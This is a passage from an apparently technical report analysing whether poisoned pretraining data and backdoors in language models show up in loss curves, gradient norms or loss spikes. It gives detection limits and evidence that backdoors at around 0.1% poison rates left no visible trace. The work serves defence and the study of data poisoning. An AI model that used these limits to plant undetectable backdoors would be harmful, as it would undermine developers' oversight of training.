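The factor of 10 is also an assumption. A very wrong prediction has a large loss, but its gradient at the model's output isn't correspondingly large. For one token, that gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Its length can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, however low the correct token's predicted probability is. A whole document can still produce a large gradient if its tokens' gradients point in similar directions.

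Whether a 2.4% rise is visible depends on how much the norm varies without the poisoned document. Squaring the gradient lengths gives extreme sequences more weight than they have in the average loss. When deviations are nearly perpendicular, the noise term is approximately the average of their squared lengths divided by $B$, so the dilution law applies to the squared lengths. If the standard deviation of the squared lengths equals their mean, a gradient 10 times the usual length produces a signal of $99/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 2.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 times the mean, the signal falls to 0.22 standard deviations. The gradient norm could therefore be more sensitive than the loss, but only if harmless sequences rarely produce unusually long gradients.

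*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) sampled gradients from different batches while training a small language model on web text. The noise was heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were much more common than in a bell curve. The noise also grew in proportion to the gradient, so there is no fixed noise level for a monitor to use.

Existing alarms on the gradient norm are designed to detect much larger changes. In *HLAT* (2024), which describes training on Amazon's Trainium chips, a spike is a norm at least 0.1 above its 20-step average, which smooths out natural variation between batches. A rise of 2.4% would reach that threshold on its own only if the norm was already above 4. *ZClip* (2025), which aims to prevent unstable training, sets its threshold from the recent mean and variation of the norm and scales down any gradient that exceeds it. This adaptive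 threshold still has to allow for the ordinary variation that hides the effect of one document.

The baseline gradient norm also changes over a long run. In *K2-V2*, it drifted upwards until about halfway through training and then declined, though it stayed above its early level. A monitor can track this drift with a moving average, but it can't use one fixed baseline for the whole run.

### The gradient noise scale

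How much of the gradient norm is noise depends on the batch size and on a quantity that McCandlish and colleagues call the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2}$$

This is the batch size at which the two terms of the squared norm are equal. Below it, most of the gradient is sampling noise, so adding sequences makes each step considerably more useful. Well above it, two random batches give almost the same gradient, so adding sequences mostly wastes computation. McCandlish and colleagues introduced the measure to help developers choose a batch size, and found that it predicts the largest useful size to within about a factor of 10.

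The noise term makes up $\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}/(\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}+B)$ of the expected squared norm, where $\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}$ is the noise scale and $B$ is the batch size in the same units. The odd sequence raises only the noise term, so its effect on the norm depends on the noise scale. The table assumes a batch of 4.2 million tokens and an odd sequence whose gradient is 10 times the usual length.

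| Noise scale | Noise share of squared norm | Rise in gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 tokens | 3.5% | 0.08% |
| 4.2 million tokens | 50% | 1.2% |
| Far above 4.2 million tokens | Nearly 100% | 2.4% |

The first row uses the average noise scale that McCandlish and colleagues measured for a small single-layer recurrent language model, an older type. The noise scale began at about 1,000 tokens and grew during training. They explain that the shared gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the variation between examples stays roughly constant. Models with lower loss have higher noise scales, so a modern large model should have one well above 150,000 tokens. A developer who matches the batch size to the noise scale would be close to the middle row.

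More recent work suggests that the variation itself also grows. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured it in models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and found that it grew as the parameters moved further from their starting values. The study moved them with random changes instead of training, which separates the effect of distance from that of the optimizer. If the same happens in training, a threshold that suits the early part of a run will give too many false alarms later.

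Measuring the noise scale takes little extra work when many processors share the batch. McCandlish and colleagues compare the squared gradient norms before and after the processors average their results. If $B_s$ is one processor's share and $B$ is the whole batch, the noise is

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{\lVert g_{B_s}\rVert^2 - \lVert g_B\rVert^2}{1/B_s - 1/B}$$

Estimates of the gradient noise scale are smoothed over many steps because single estimates are unreliable. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) measures gradients for individual examples and finds that those from the normalization layers, a small part of the model, are enough to predict the noise scale of the whole model. *OpenGNS* (2026) provides an open dataset of noise scales that includes language models.

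These measurements were designed for choosing batch sizes, and smoothing them over many steps would hide the effect of a single document. But they use gradient norms taken before the processors average their results, and those norms are much more useful for monitoring than the global norm.

### What finer resolution buys

Suppose the batch in the worked example is split across 1,024 processors, with two sequences on each. The dilution law then applies to each processor's share with $B = 2$. On the processor that holds the poisoned document, the average loss rises by about 4.2 nats, against noise of $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$ nats. That is a shift of about 12 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for the loss of the whole batch.

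Measuring over fewer sequences makes the gradient norm more sensitive to a poisoned document, by as much as it does the loss. With two sequences, nearly all of the squared norm is noise, and a poisoned document whose gradient is 10 times the usual length makes the norm about 7 times as large as normal. In the full batch, the same gradient added 2.4% to the norm.

The whole run would produce about 63 million processor-level losses. If they followed a bell curve, an alarm set at six standard deviations would most likely never go off on clean data, and it would catch practically every gibberish document.

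Some harmless web text is as hard to predict as gibberish, so real losses don't follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation doesn't show how common such text is. For a bell curve, the chance of a value at least 12 standard deviations above the mean is around 1 in $10^{32}$. From the mean and standard deviation alone, we can guarantee only that the chance is below 0.7%, which would allow about 450,000 false alarms in the run.

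The true number is between these extremes and depends on the developer's data. Suppose 1 harmless sequence in 100,000 is as hard to predict as the gibberish. The run would contain about 1,270 of them, so if a monitor caught all 250 poisoned documents, about one in six of its alarms would be for a poisoned document. Someone could read all of the roughly 1,500 flagged documents, so this monitor would still be far more useful than one on the batch loss. Fluent poison would still be hard to detect, because at 3 nats per token it would raise the loss of a two-sequence share by only about 1.2 standard deviations.

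### The theory of rare and weak effects

Statisticians have studied a general version of this problem, in which a large number of scores are nearly all noise and a few may be shifted slightly upwards. Testing whether any scores are shifted is easier than identifying which ones. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give the example of detecting a biological attack early, when a few places report slightly more illness than usual but none is alarming on its own.

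One of two obvious approaches is to add up all the scores. If $k$ of $n$ scores are shifted by $\mu$ standard deviations, the total moves by $k\mu$, while its noise is $\sqrt{n}$. The sum is of little use when $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, unless the shifts are very large. In the worked example, 250 of 127 million sequences are poisoned, and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 11,300. Each poisoned sequence's score is shifted by nearly 17 standard deviations, but the total moves by 0.37 of its own standard deviation.

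The other approach is to look at the largest score. If clean scores followed a bell curve, the largest of 127 million would rarely exceed about 6, so a shift of 17 would be obvious. But this approach can miss individually weak effects, because the largest clean scores can exceed them.

Donoho and Jin analyse a method called higher criticism, based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey, which can detect effects that both approaches miss. Tukey told of a young researcher who ran 250 tests and was pleased that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone should produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels $\alpha$ and takes the most surprising result:

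$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left[(\text{share of tests significant at level }\alpha) - \alpha\right]}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

The upper limit $\alpha_0$ is often one half. In one simulation, 1,000 of a million scores were shifted by 2.04 standard deviations. This moves the sum of the scores by only about two standard deviations, and the largest clean scores are around 5. But about 23 of a million clean scores should exceed 4.07, and with the shifted scores included, about 44 should. That excess is more than four times the expected variation in the count, so the count would show that some scores were shifted, though not which ones.

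There is also a limit that no method can pass. Donoho and Jin write the share of shifted scores as $n^{-\beta}$ and the size of the shift as $\mu = \sqrt{2r\ln n}$. When the shifted scores are fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$, so that $\beta$ lies between ½ and 1, detection is possible for large $n$ only if $r$ exceeds

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

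Above this boundary, the higher criticism test detects the shifts without requiring their number or size, but below it even a test designed for the exact number and size does no better than guessing.

For 250 poisoned sequences among 127 million, $\beta$ is about 0.70, and the boundary corresponds to a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations. With $s = 0.5$ and documents that fill 82% of a sequence, the poison would need a loss of about 3.7 nats per token to be detectable, compared with 2 for ordinary text. Gibberish would exceed that even at 5 nats, but a monitor that used only the losses of single sequences couldn't reliably detect fluent poison at 3 nats. The boundary is exact only as $n$ goes to infinity, so 3.7 nats is a rough guide.

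For batch losses we can calculate a limit directly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned steps, $\mu$ the shift on each and $n$ the number of steps. If the noise is Gaussian and each step is poisoned independently with probability $\varepsilon$, a standard inequality gives

$$\text{detection power} - \text{false alarm rate} \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\left[1+\varepsilon^2\left(e^{\mu^2}-1\right)\right]^n - 1}$$

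In the worked example, $\varepsilon = 0.004$, $\mu = 0.37$ and $n = 62{,}000$, which makes the right-hand side about 0.20. Any test that uses only the batch losses and gives a false alarm in 5% of clean runs therefore detects the poison in at most 25% of poisoned runs. Adding up the losses detects it in about 10%. A better statistical method could improve on the sum slightly, but the averaging has already removed most of the information.

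All of these methods depend on knowing how clean scores are distributed, especially far from the mean. Higher criticism also works with some distributions other than the bell curve, but the user has to know which one applies. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, use data on gene activity in leukaemia patients to show how much this can matter. The probability of such a strong result by chance was about 0.00005 when they assumed a bell curve for genes unrelated to the disease, but about 0.01 when they estimated it by shuffling the data.

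Shuffling the documents in a training set doesn't remove the poison, because they stay poisoned in any order. The developer has to measure the distribution of clean losses on trusted text and at a similar stage of training. That text also has to include enough of the strange but harmless writing found on the web, or the monitor will flag such writing as poison.

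## How much bad data must there be before the training curves show it?

In controlled experiments, the loss has diverged (risen without recovering) only when bad data made up at least several percent of the training tokens, and many runs did not diverge even with far more. At a poison rate of about 0.1%, two working backdoors had no visible effect on the loss or the gradient norm. Small amounts of poison can still raise the clean loss slightly, but the rise is visible only in comparison with a second run trained on clean data.

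### Random tokens and divergence

Engineers have long suspected that junk in web text destabilises large training runs. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* by mixing random tokens into clean text drawn from the data used for Meta's Llama 4 models. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and varied the noise ratio, the share of all tokens that are random. Each run lasted up to 20,000 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, or roughly 5 billion tokens in total.

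Two of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise diverged, even though the runs differed only in random seed. The researchers therefore trained 20 models for each setting and reported the share that diverged. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest earlier value for at least 600 consecutive steps. None of the 20 clean runs at any model size met that definition, so the divergences came from the noise.

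No run of a 540-million-parameter model diverged at 30% noise, and every run did at 70%. Larger models diverged more often at the same noise ratio. Adding layers made training much less stable, whereas widening a 10-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect. In the most extreme case, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs at only 5% noise.

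Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often training diverges. Three divergences in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%, and zero divergences in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The 540-million-parameter model might therefore diverge occasionally at 30% noise.

The definition also leaves out spikes, which are sudden rises that recover. One of the two stable runs at 15% noise had several spikes. An engineer watching that curve would have noticed them, so noise may become visible at lower ratios than the divergence rates suggest. Zhang, Garg and colleagues don't report how often spikes occurred.

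Many production models have more than 35 layers and train for far longer than 20,000 steps, so they may be more sensitive than the models in this experiment. But they would have to be much more sensitive for a realistic attack to make them diverge, because a noise ratio of 5% is about 30,000 times the poison rate at which Souly and colleagues backdoored their 13-billion-parameter model.

### Why some noise does more damage

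In an earlier and more reassuring study, *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that random noise raised next-token loss by much less than the share of noise in the data. They also warned that the loss doesn't fully determine how well a model performs on later tasks, so noise could do harm that the loss doesn't show.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of noise. Ru and colleagues drew their random tokens from the tokenizer's whole vocabulary and reported no spikes or divergences. Real junk often uses far fewer distinct tokens, such as a page of hash codes that contains only digits and a few letters.

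To test this, Zhang, Garg and colleagues fixed the noise ratio at 55% and drew the noise from sets of 5 to 200,000 different tokens. Training diverged more often when the set was smaller. The choice of the five tokens made almost no difference, even when one set was very common in the clean text and another never appeared in it. Inserting noise between the clean tokens caused more divergences than overwriting clean tokens with it. Their experiments on model size inserted noise from a set of five tokens, the most damaging combination, so the divergence rates above are close to a worst case for random noise.

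Souly and colleagues drew their gibberish from a whole vocabulary, so it most resembles the kind of noise that destabilises training least. They put it in long blocks inside a few documents, whereas Zhang, Garg and colleagues scattered noise through every document. Neither study tested whether concentrating the same amount of noise in a few places makes it more or less harmful. Fluent poison is even less like the noise in these experiments.

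### A stabiliser that removes the warning

Divergence depends on the model's design as well as on its data. In the attention layers of a language model, each token has a query vector and a key vector. The model compares the query $q_i$ of one token with the key $k_j$ of another by computing an attention logit:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns these logits into weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. If the logits become very large, nearly all the weight falls on a single token and training can become unstable.

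Zhang, Garg and colleagues compared runs that diverged because of noise with runs on clean data that diverged because the learning rate was too high. They measured the largest attention logit at step 1,000, when the earliest divergences began.

| Cause of instability | Largest attention logit above which some runs diverged |
|---|---|
| Noisy data | About 1,800 |
| Learning rate too high | About 4,000 |

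The thresholds were about the same at every model size compared. In runs with noisy data, the largest logit never exceeded 4,000, even at noise ratios where all of the runs diverged. A run that diverges with a largest logit between the two thresholds therefore probably has a data problem.

The test is useful after a divergence, but it doesn't detect small amounts of poison. The noise ratios in this comparison ranged from 30% to 70%. When a logit exceeds the threshold, some runs with those settings will diverge, but others with equally large logits may finish normally. The thresholds also depend on the training schedule. Earlier research on learning rates put the higher threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of longer runs.

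The logits grew because the query and key vectors became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. QK-layernorm, a common technique, addresses this by rescaling both vectors before the model compares them. When Zhang, Garg and colleagues added it to the 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged, even at 70% noise, where all 20 had diverged without it.

A model with QK-layernorm can train smoothly on data that are mostly random tokens, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that the data are clean. The noise still does harm. Among stable runs without QK-layernorm, those with more noise had a higher loss on clean tokens, and the researchers recommend cleaning the data wherever possible.

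Using a mixture-of-experts design mattered less. These models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. The routing could in principle concentrate the noise in some subnetworks, but those that received more noise didn't produce larger outputs.

### Noise can lift the whole curve

A run doesn't have to diverge for noise to change its loss. Suppose each token is noise with probability $\alpha$, drawn evenly from $k$ tokens that never occur in clean text. If clean text has a loss of $L$ nats per token, the lowest average loss a model can reach on the mixture is

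$$(1-\alpha)L + \alpha\ln k - \alpha\ln\alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

The first two terms are the loss from predicting clean tokens and noise tokens. The last two are the loss from not knowing which kind comes next. With $L = 2$, five distinct noise tokens and a noise ratio of 5%, the total loss is 2.18 nats. This is 0.18 nats higher than for clean text, an increase about 16 times the ordinary variation between batches in the previous section's worked example.

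Whether anyone would notice depends on when the noise begins. If an insider added it halfway through the run, the loss would jump. If the noise were there from the first step and spread evenly, the whole curve would be higher but have its usual shape. Someone with no other run to compare it with could conclude that the dataset was harder to predict. Shuffling spreads an outside attacker's documents evenly.

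### Two backdoors in an otherwise normal run

A more realistic test uses poison that works, at rates an attacker might achieve, and compares the curves with those of a nearly identical clean run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran such a test in *Train Once, Answer All* while studying whether researchers could save money by running many pretraining experiments in one training run. This works only if the experiments don't disturb the run or each other.

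In one study, researchers retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2, a fully open model family, on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments within that training run. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. One experiment planted two backdoors, and both worked. The trigger that made the model repeat its prompt had a poison rate of 0.1%, and the trigger that made it write gibberish had a poison rate of 0.01%. The other nine experiments covered subjects such as memorisation, mathematical reasoning and leaked test questions.

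The clean run had the same architecture, starting parameters and learning rates, and it used the same batches in the same order except where an experiment changed them. This removes most of the usual variation between runs.

| Measurement | Clean run | Run with ten experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss on held-out text (nats per token) | 2.6088 | 2.6100 |
| Accuracy on 10,000 held-out test questions | 55.51% | 55.15% |

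The difference in loss is 0.0012 nats. The difference in accuracy is 0.36 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about 0.5 points on a test of that size. The run with the experiments had no significant spikes in its loss or gradient norm.

The batch losses of the two runs rose and fell together even late in training, because both depended mainly on which text was in the batch. The gradient norms had similar magnitudes but followed each other less closely. Bordt and Pawelczyk also restarted the clean run with its data in a different order and compared the first ten steps. Reshuffling appeared to change the loss more than adding all ten experiments did.

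The poison was far denser here than in the main experiments of Souly and colleagues. The two backdoors used about 235 million tokens, so an average batch of 2.1 million tokens contained about 2,350 poisoned ones. That is longer than one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. Their largest run would have had only about one such document per thousand batches, with batches half the size. Even so, the loss and gradient norm would have given no reason to suspect a backdoor.

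The test was milder than the figure of 1.8% suggests, because most of the 3.7 billion changed tokens were still suitable as training text. About 2.6 billion were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the training data, and another 0.9 billion came from other datasets or from language models. Only 250 million were unusual, and most of those were normal tokens with a little numerical noise added as a watermark. The result therefore shows that poison can go unnoticed when it makes up about 0.1% of the training data, but doesn't show that this is true at 1.8%.

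It also can't show how much of the 0.0012 nats came from the backdoors. If none of the other experiments lowered the loss, the backdoors added at most 0.0012 nats.

### How the clean loss rises with the poison rate

Bad data should make a model gradually worse when there is too little of it to cause divergence but enough to leave a visible trace. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how quickly this happens. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations. In one version, the model's reply after a trigger was gibberish, and in the other it was a French translation of an English document.

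For each poison rate $\varepsilon$, they compared the poisoned model with a clean model that had the same architecture, amount of training and learning-rate schedule. They tested both on the same clean text and measured the relative increase in perplexity:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1$$

When the fractional increase in perplexity on clean text is small, it almost equals the increase in loss, $\Delta$. For example, a perplexity 1% higher means a clean loss about 0.01 nats higher. $\Delta$ measures how much worse the model has become at predicting clean text. Poisoned text also raises the batch loss directly because it is hard to predict, but that is a separate effect, diluted by the clean text in the batch.

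The damage $\Delta$ approximately followed a power law in the amount of poison $\varepsilon$, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the attacker uses less poison. A tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage if $a = 1$ and a hundredth if $a = 2$.

Halder and colleagues prove that $a$ should generally be 2 if training is a smooth problem that has reached its optimum. Consider a model with one parameter $\theta$. Suppose its loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on clean text and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ on poisoned text. Clean training would end at $\theta = 0$. With a share $\varepsilon$ of poison, training minimises

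$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tfrac12\theta^2 + \varepsilon\,\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$$

and the minimum is at $\theta = \varepsilon$. The parameter has moved in proportion to the poison, but the clean loss has risen only by $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$, because the bottom of the curve is flat. The general proof applies the same reasoning to any number of parameters. The poison shifts the solution by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the shift.

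The measured exponents began near 1 early in training, then tended to fall in the smaller models and rise in the larger ones, rather than settling at 2. At the end of the planned training, larger models had larger exponents and a larger constant $C$.

The exponent can be 1 because real training stops before reaching an optimum and the training data never match the test text exactly. The clean loss therefore still has a slope where training ends, so a small shift in the weights changes it in direct proportion.

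For exponents between 1 and 2, Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on how unevenly a model learns. Some combinations of parameters affect the loss strongly, and training settles them quickly. Others hardly affect it and are still far from their best values when training stops. Longer training reduces these remaining errors, but it also gives the poison time to move the model further in the same directions. Let the remaining clean error shrink with training time $T$ as $T^{-\beta}$ and the influence of the poison grow as $T^{\gamma}$. At the training time where the two effects balance, the exponent is

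$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

This depends on there being many slow directions. The researchers found a pattern consistent with that in a model with 168 million parameters. Their measurement, combined with the theory's default assumptions, gives an exponent of about 1.14. They present the theory as only a plausible mechanism because they haven't confirmed several of its assumptions by experiment.

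### Extending the law to 250 documents

Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than backdoor research does because they wanted to measure overall damage. To apply their law to a realistic attack, we have to extrapolate far below the rates they tested. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, for example, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens.

As a starting point, suppose that Bordt and Pawelczyk's two backdoors caused the entire rise of 0.0012 nats at their combined poison rate of 0.11%. The table shows the rise in clean loss at a poison rate of 0.00016% for several exponents. It compares each rise with 0.0027 nats, the standard deviation that Ajroldi and colleagues found between small models trained with different random seeds.

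| Exponent | Rise in clean loss at 0.00016% (nats) | Seed variation divided by the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 60 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.0000017 | 1,600 |
| 1.14 | 0.0000007 | 3,900 |
| 2 (quadratic) | 0.0000000024 | 1.1 million |

These numbers combine different models and different kinds of poison, so only their rough size matters. Under the linear law the rise is far too small to measure, and under the quadratic law it is about 700 times smaller still.

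The first row is there because Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold at very low poison rates. They worked out the reason in a simplified model that can be solved exactly. When clean data are plentiful, every parameter depends on many clean examples, which dilute the poison. When data are sparse relative to the number of parameters, some parameters depend on only a few examples, and a single poisoned one can push such a parameter far from its correct value. The total damage is then proportional to the number of parameters hit and shrinks more slowly as the poison rate falls. In one version of the model, the exponent is 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with sparse data.

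The measured law is expected to hold only while the poison rate is above roughly the ratio of effective parameters to effective data, which is unknown for real language models. If the poison rate in a run with 250 poisoned documents is below that ratio, a linear forecast could understate the damage. But even if the exponent were 0.5 at every poison rate from 0.11% down to that run's rate, the rise in loss would be a sixtieth of the variation between seeds.

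A rise in loss of 0.01 nats would be visible, since it is nearly four times the variation between seeds. With the same starting point, producing that rise would take a poison rate of about 0.9% under the linear law and 0.3% under the quadratic law. The quadratic figure is lower because damage above the starting point grows faster under that law. In a run of 260 billion tokens, 0.3% would be around 500,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, or 2,000 times as many as their backdoor needed.

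### The missing clean run

All of these comparisons require a clean run, but a developer training a large model normally has only one curve and doesn't know whether it is clean. Halder and colleagues define their measure against a clean model, and the difference of 0.0012 nats is meaningful only because Bordt and Pawelczyk matched two runs so closely.

Training a second model of the same size for comparison would double the cost and require data known to be free of poison. A developer with a trusted copy of the same dataset could find every changed document by comparing the files, without training anything. If the second run used the same suspect data, both models would learn from the same poison, and comparing them would not reveal it.

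In practice, the final loss has to be compared with a forecast based on smaller models or earlier runs. The forecast adds its own error to the variation between seeds, and it has to allow for every deliberate change in the data or training settings. Training the smaller models on random samples of the same dataset doesn't solve the problem, because the samples contain about the same share of poison as the whole and the forecast would already include its effect.

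## When the loss does spike, is poison a likely cause?

Poison is probably not the cause of a given loss spike. Developers have traced spikes to optimizer settings, low-precision arithmetic, hardware faults and ordinary junk text, and a large run can have hundreds of spikes. Under the illustrative assumptions below, the chance that a given spike falls on a poisoned step is well under 1%. A spike is still worth investigating, because it narrows the search to a few batches out of many thousands.

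### PaLM, GLM-130B and OLMo 2

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, is the best-known case of loss spikes. *COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 of them. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data around it, several hundred batches according to *ZClip*.

They also tested whether the data were to blame by training on the same batches from different checkpoints. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spikes did not recur, while *ZClip* reports that they did not recur consistently. So the batches alone can't explain the spikes, which seem to have also required a particular state of the model and optimizer. By contrast, a batch with enough gibberish to raise the loss directly would raise it from any nearby checkpoint.

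*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that training a 130-billion-parameter English and Chinese model usually collapsed a few steps after a jump in the gradient norm. The jump usually came from the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Early in training, that layer's gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. Multiplying the embedding gradient by 0.1 removed most of the spikes without any change to the data. The final run diverged only three times, all late in training, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped to stabilise training then too.

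Later evidence suggests that the gradient norm gives very little advance warning. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the previous ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The rise in the last ten steps may be the start of the spike itself.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that text can cause spikes. The batches where an earlier OLMo model had spiked contained many long runs of repeated n-grams (short sequences of tokens). But the same repeated text could cause a spike in a large model and not in a smaller one, or cause one only before the data was reshuffled. It also appeared in batches that caused no spike.

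They removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row, and made the training code ignore the loss on any such repeated sequences that remained. In a comparison of two runs, ignoring that loss eliminated many gradient spikes but not all.

To compare runs, Walsh and colleagues defined a spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the rolling average of the previous 1,000 values. They applied it mainly to the loss and the gradient norm. If the values followed a bell curve, fewer than one in 100 billion would count as a spike. In a test designed to produce spikes quickly, changing only how they set the model's starting parameters reduced the gradient norm's score from 0.40 to 0.03.

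A loss spike of seven standard deviations is hard to produce with poison. In the earlier worked example, one gibberish document raised the batch loss by 0.37 standard deviations, so about 19 would have to be in the same batch to cause a spike that large. Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, since *AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ten standard deviations instead of seven.

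### Spikes without bad data

A loss can spike even when the data never change. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has two parameters and the loss

$$\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

Any pair with $w_1w_2=1$ is a perfect solution. Near these solutions, the curvature of the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. If the learning rate times this curvature exceeds 2, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.95, the loss in the example rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle in a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of $2/0.95 \approx 2.11$.

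Adam, the optimizer that most language-model developers use in some form, can cause overshooting in another way. It divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its past squared gradients. After a period of small gradients, this average is low, so the updates can become too large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that the average declined before each of seven spikes in a small language model. Giving recent gradients more weight in the average reduced the spikes.

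Low-precision arithmetic can also destabilise training. Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters and varied the precision of the final layer, which scores each possible next token. With 16-bit arithmetic, the loss eventually rose and did not recover, but training stayed stable with 32-bit arithmetic for all five random seeds. They used unusually high learning rates to provoke the problem and caution that spikes in larger models may differ.

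Wang and colleagues list bad data as one of four common sources of spikes, alongside hardware faults, numerical precision and the settings of the optimizer and normalization layers. They found that resuming training with the same data and random seed could avoid a spike. The only difference between the runs was tiny random variation in how the hardware computed attention gradients.

These experiments show what can cause a spike, but not how often each cause produces one in practice. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* describes the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem.

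### Spikes in recent training runs

The public logs of *K2-Horizon* allow an unusually good comparison because two pairs of its models trained on identical batches in the same order. The table uses the earlier spike threshold and counts spike episodes both in the history that led to each final model and on branches the team abandoned after returning to an earlier checkpoint.

| Model | Data order | Episodes in final history | Episodes on abandoned branches |
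|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion | A | 225 | 1 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | A | 30 | 3 |
| 7 billion | B | 403 | 106 |
| 32 billion | B | 100 | 5 |

One model had more than seven times as many episodes in its final history as its partner trained on the same data, and another had four times as many as its partner. The number of spikes therefore depends heavily on the model and its settings. *K2-Horizon* doesn't report how many spikes occurred at the same steps in both partners, which would show how much the batches contributed.

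The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 154 episodes in its final history of 450,000 steps and 222 on abandoned branches. At one point its loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from a checkpoint shortly before the jump, and five of the six attempts that reached the same place spiked again. When the team went back about 3,500 steps and trained forward again, the model passed that place without a spike, as PaLM had, which suggests that the batch alone was not the cause. More spikes appeared a few hundred steps later.

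The learning-rate schedule also seems to affect when spikes occur. In *K2-V2*, whose learning rate fell over the run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. The five larger *K2-Horizon* models kept a constant learning rate, and only about half of their spikes came that early. The team suspects the constant rate is the reason.

Other recent runs were much more stable. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) plots the loss at every step without smoothing and shows a single spike. Stable training doesn't rule out poisoned data, as Bordt and Pawelczyk's backdoored run showed.

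### How probable is poison, given a spike?

Bayes' rule combines how common poison is with how much more often poisoned steps spike than clean ones:

$$P(\text{poison}\mid\text{spike})=\frac{P(\text{spike}\mid\text{poison})\,P(\text{poison})}{P(\text{spike}\mid\text{poison})\,P(\text{poison})+P(\text{spike}\mid\text{clean})\,P(\text{clean})}$$

Here "poison" means that the step's batch contains at least one poisoned document. The following numbers are illustrative.

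- One training run in 100 is poisoned.
- A poisoned run has 62,000 steps, and 250 of them contain a poisoned document.
- A clean step has a 1 in 3,000 chance of starting a spike, which gives about 21 spikes per run.
- A poisoned step is ten times as likely to start one, a chance of 1 in 300.

The last assumption is fairly favorable to the monitor. If losses followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations would make a value more than five standard deviations above the mean about six times as likely. Real losses take extreme values more often, so the factor would be smaller.

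Before anyone looks at the loss, the chance that a given step contains poison is $0.01 \times 250/62{,}000$, or about 1 in 25,000. A spike raises that chance to about 1 in 2,500, or 0.04%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Chance that a spike falls on a poisoned step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
| Poisoned steps spike no more often than clean ones | 0.004% |
| Clean steps spike a tenth as often, about twice per run | 0.4% |
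| The run is certainly poisoned | 4% |
| Every poisoned step spikes | 11% |

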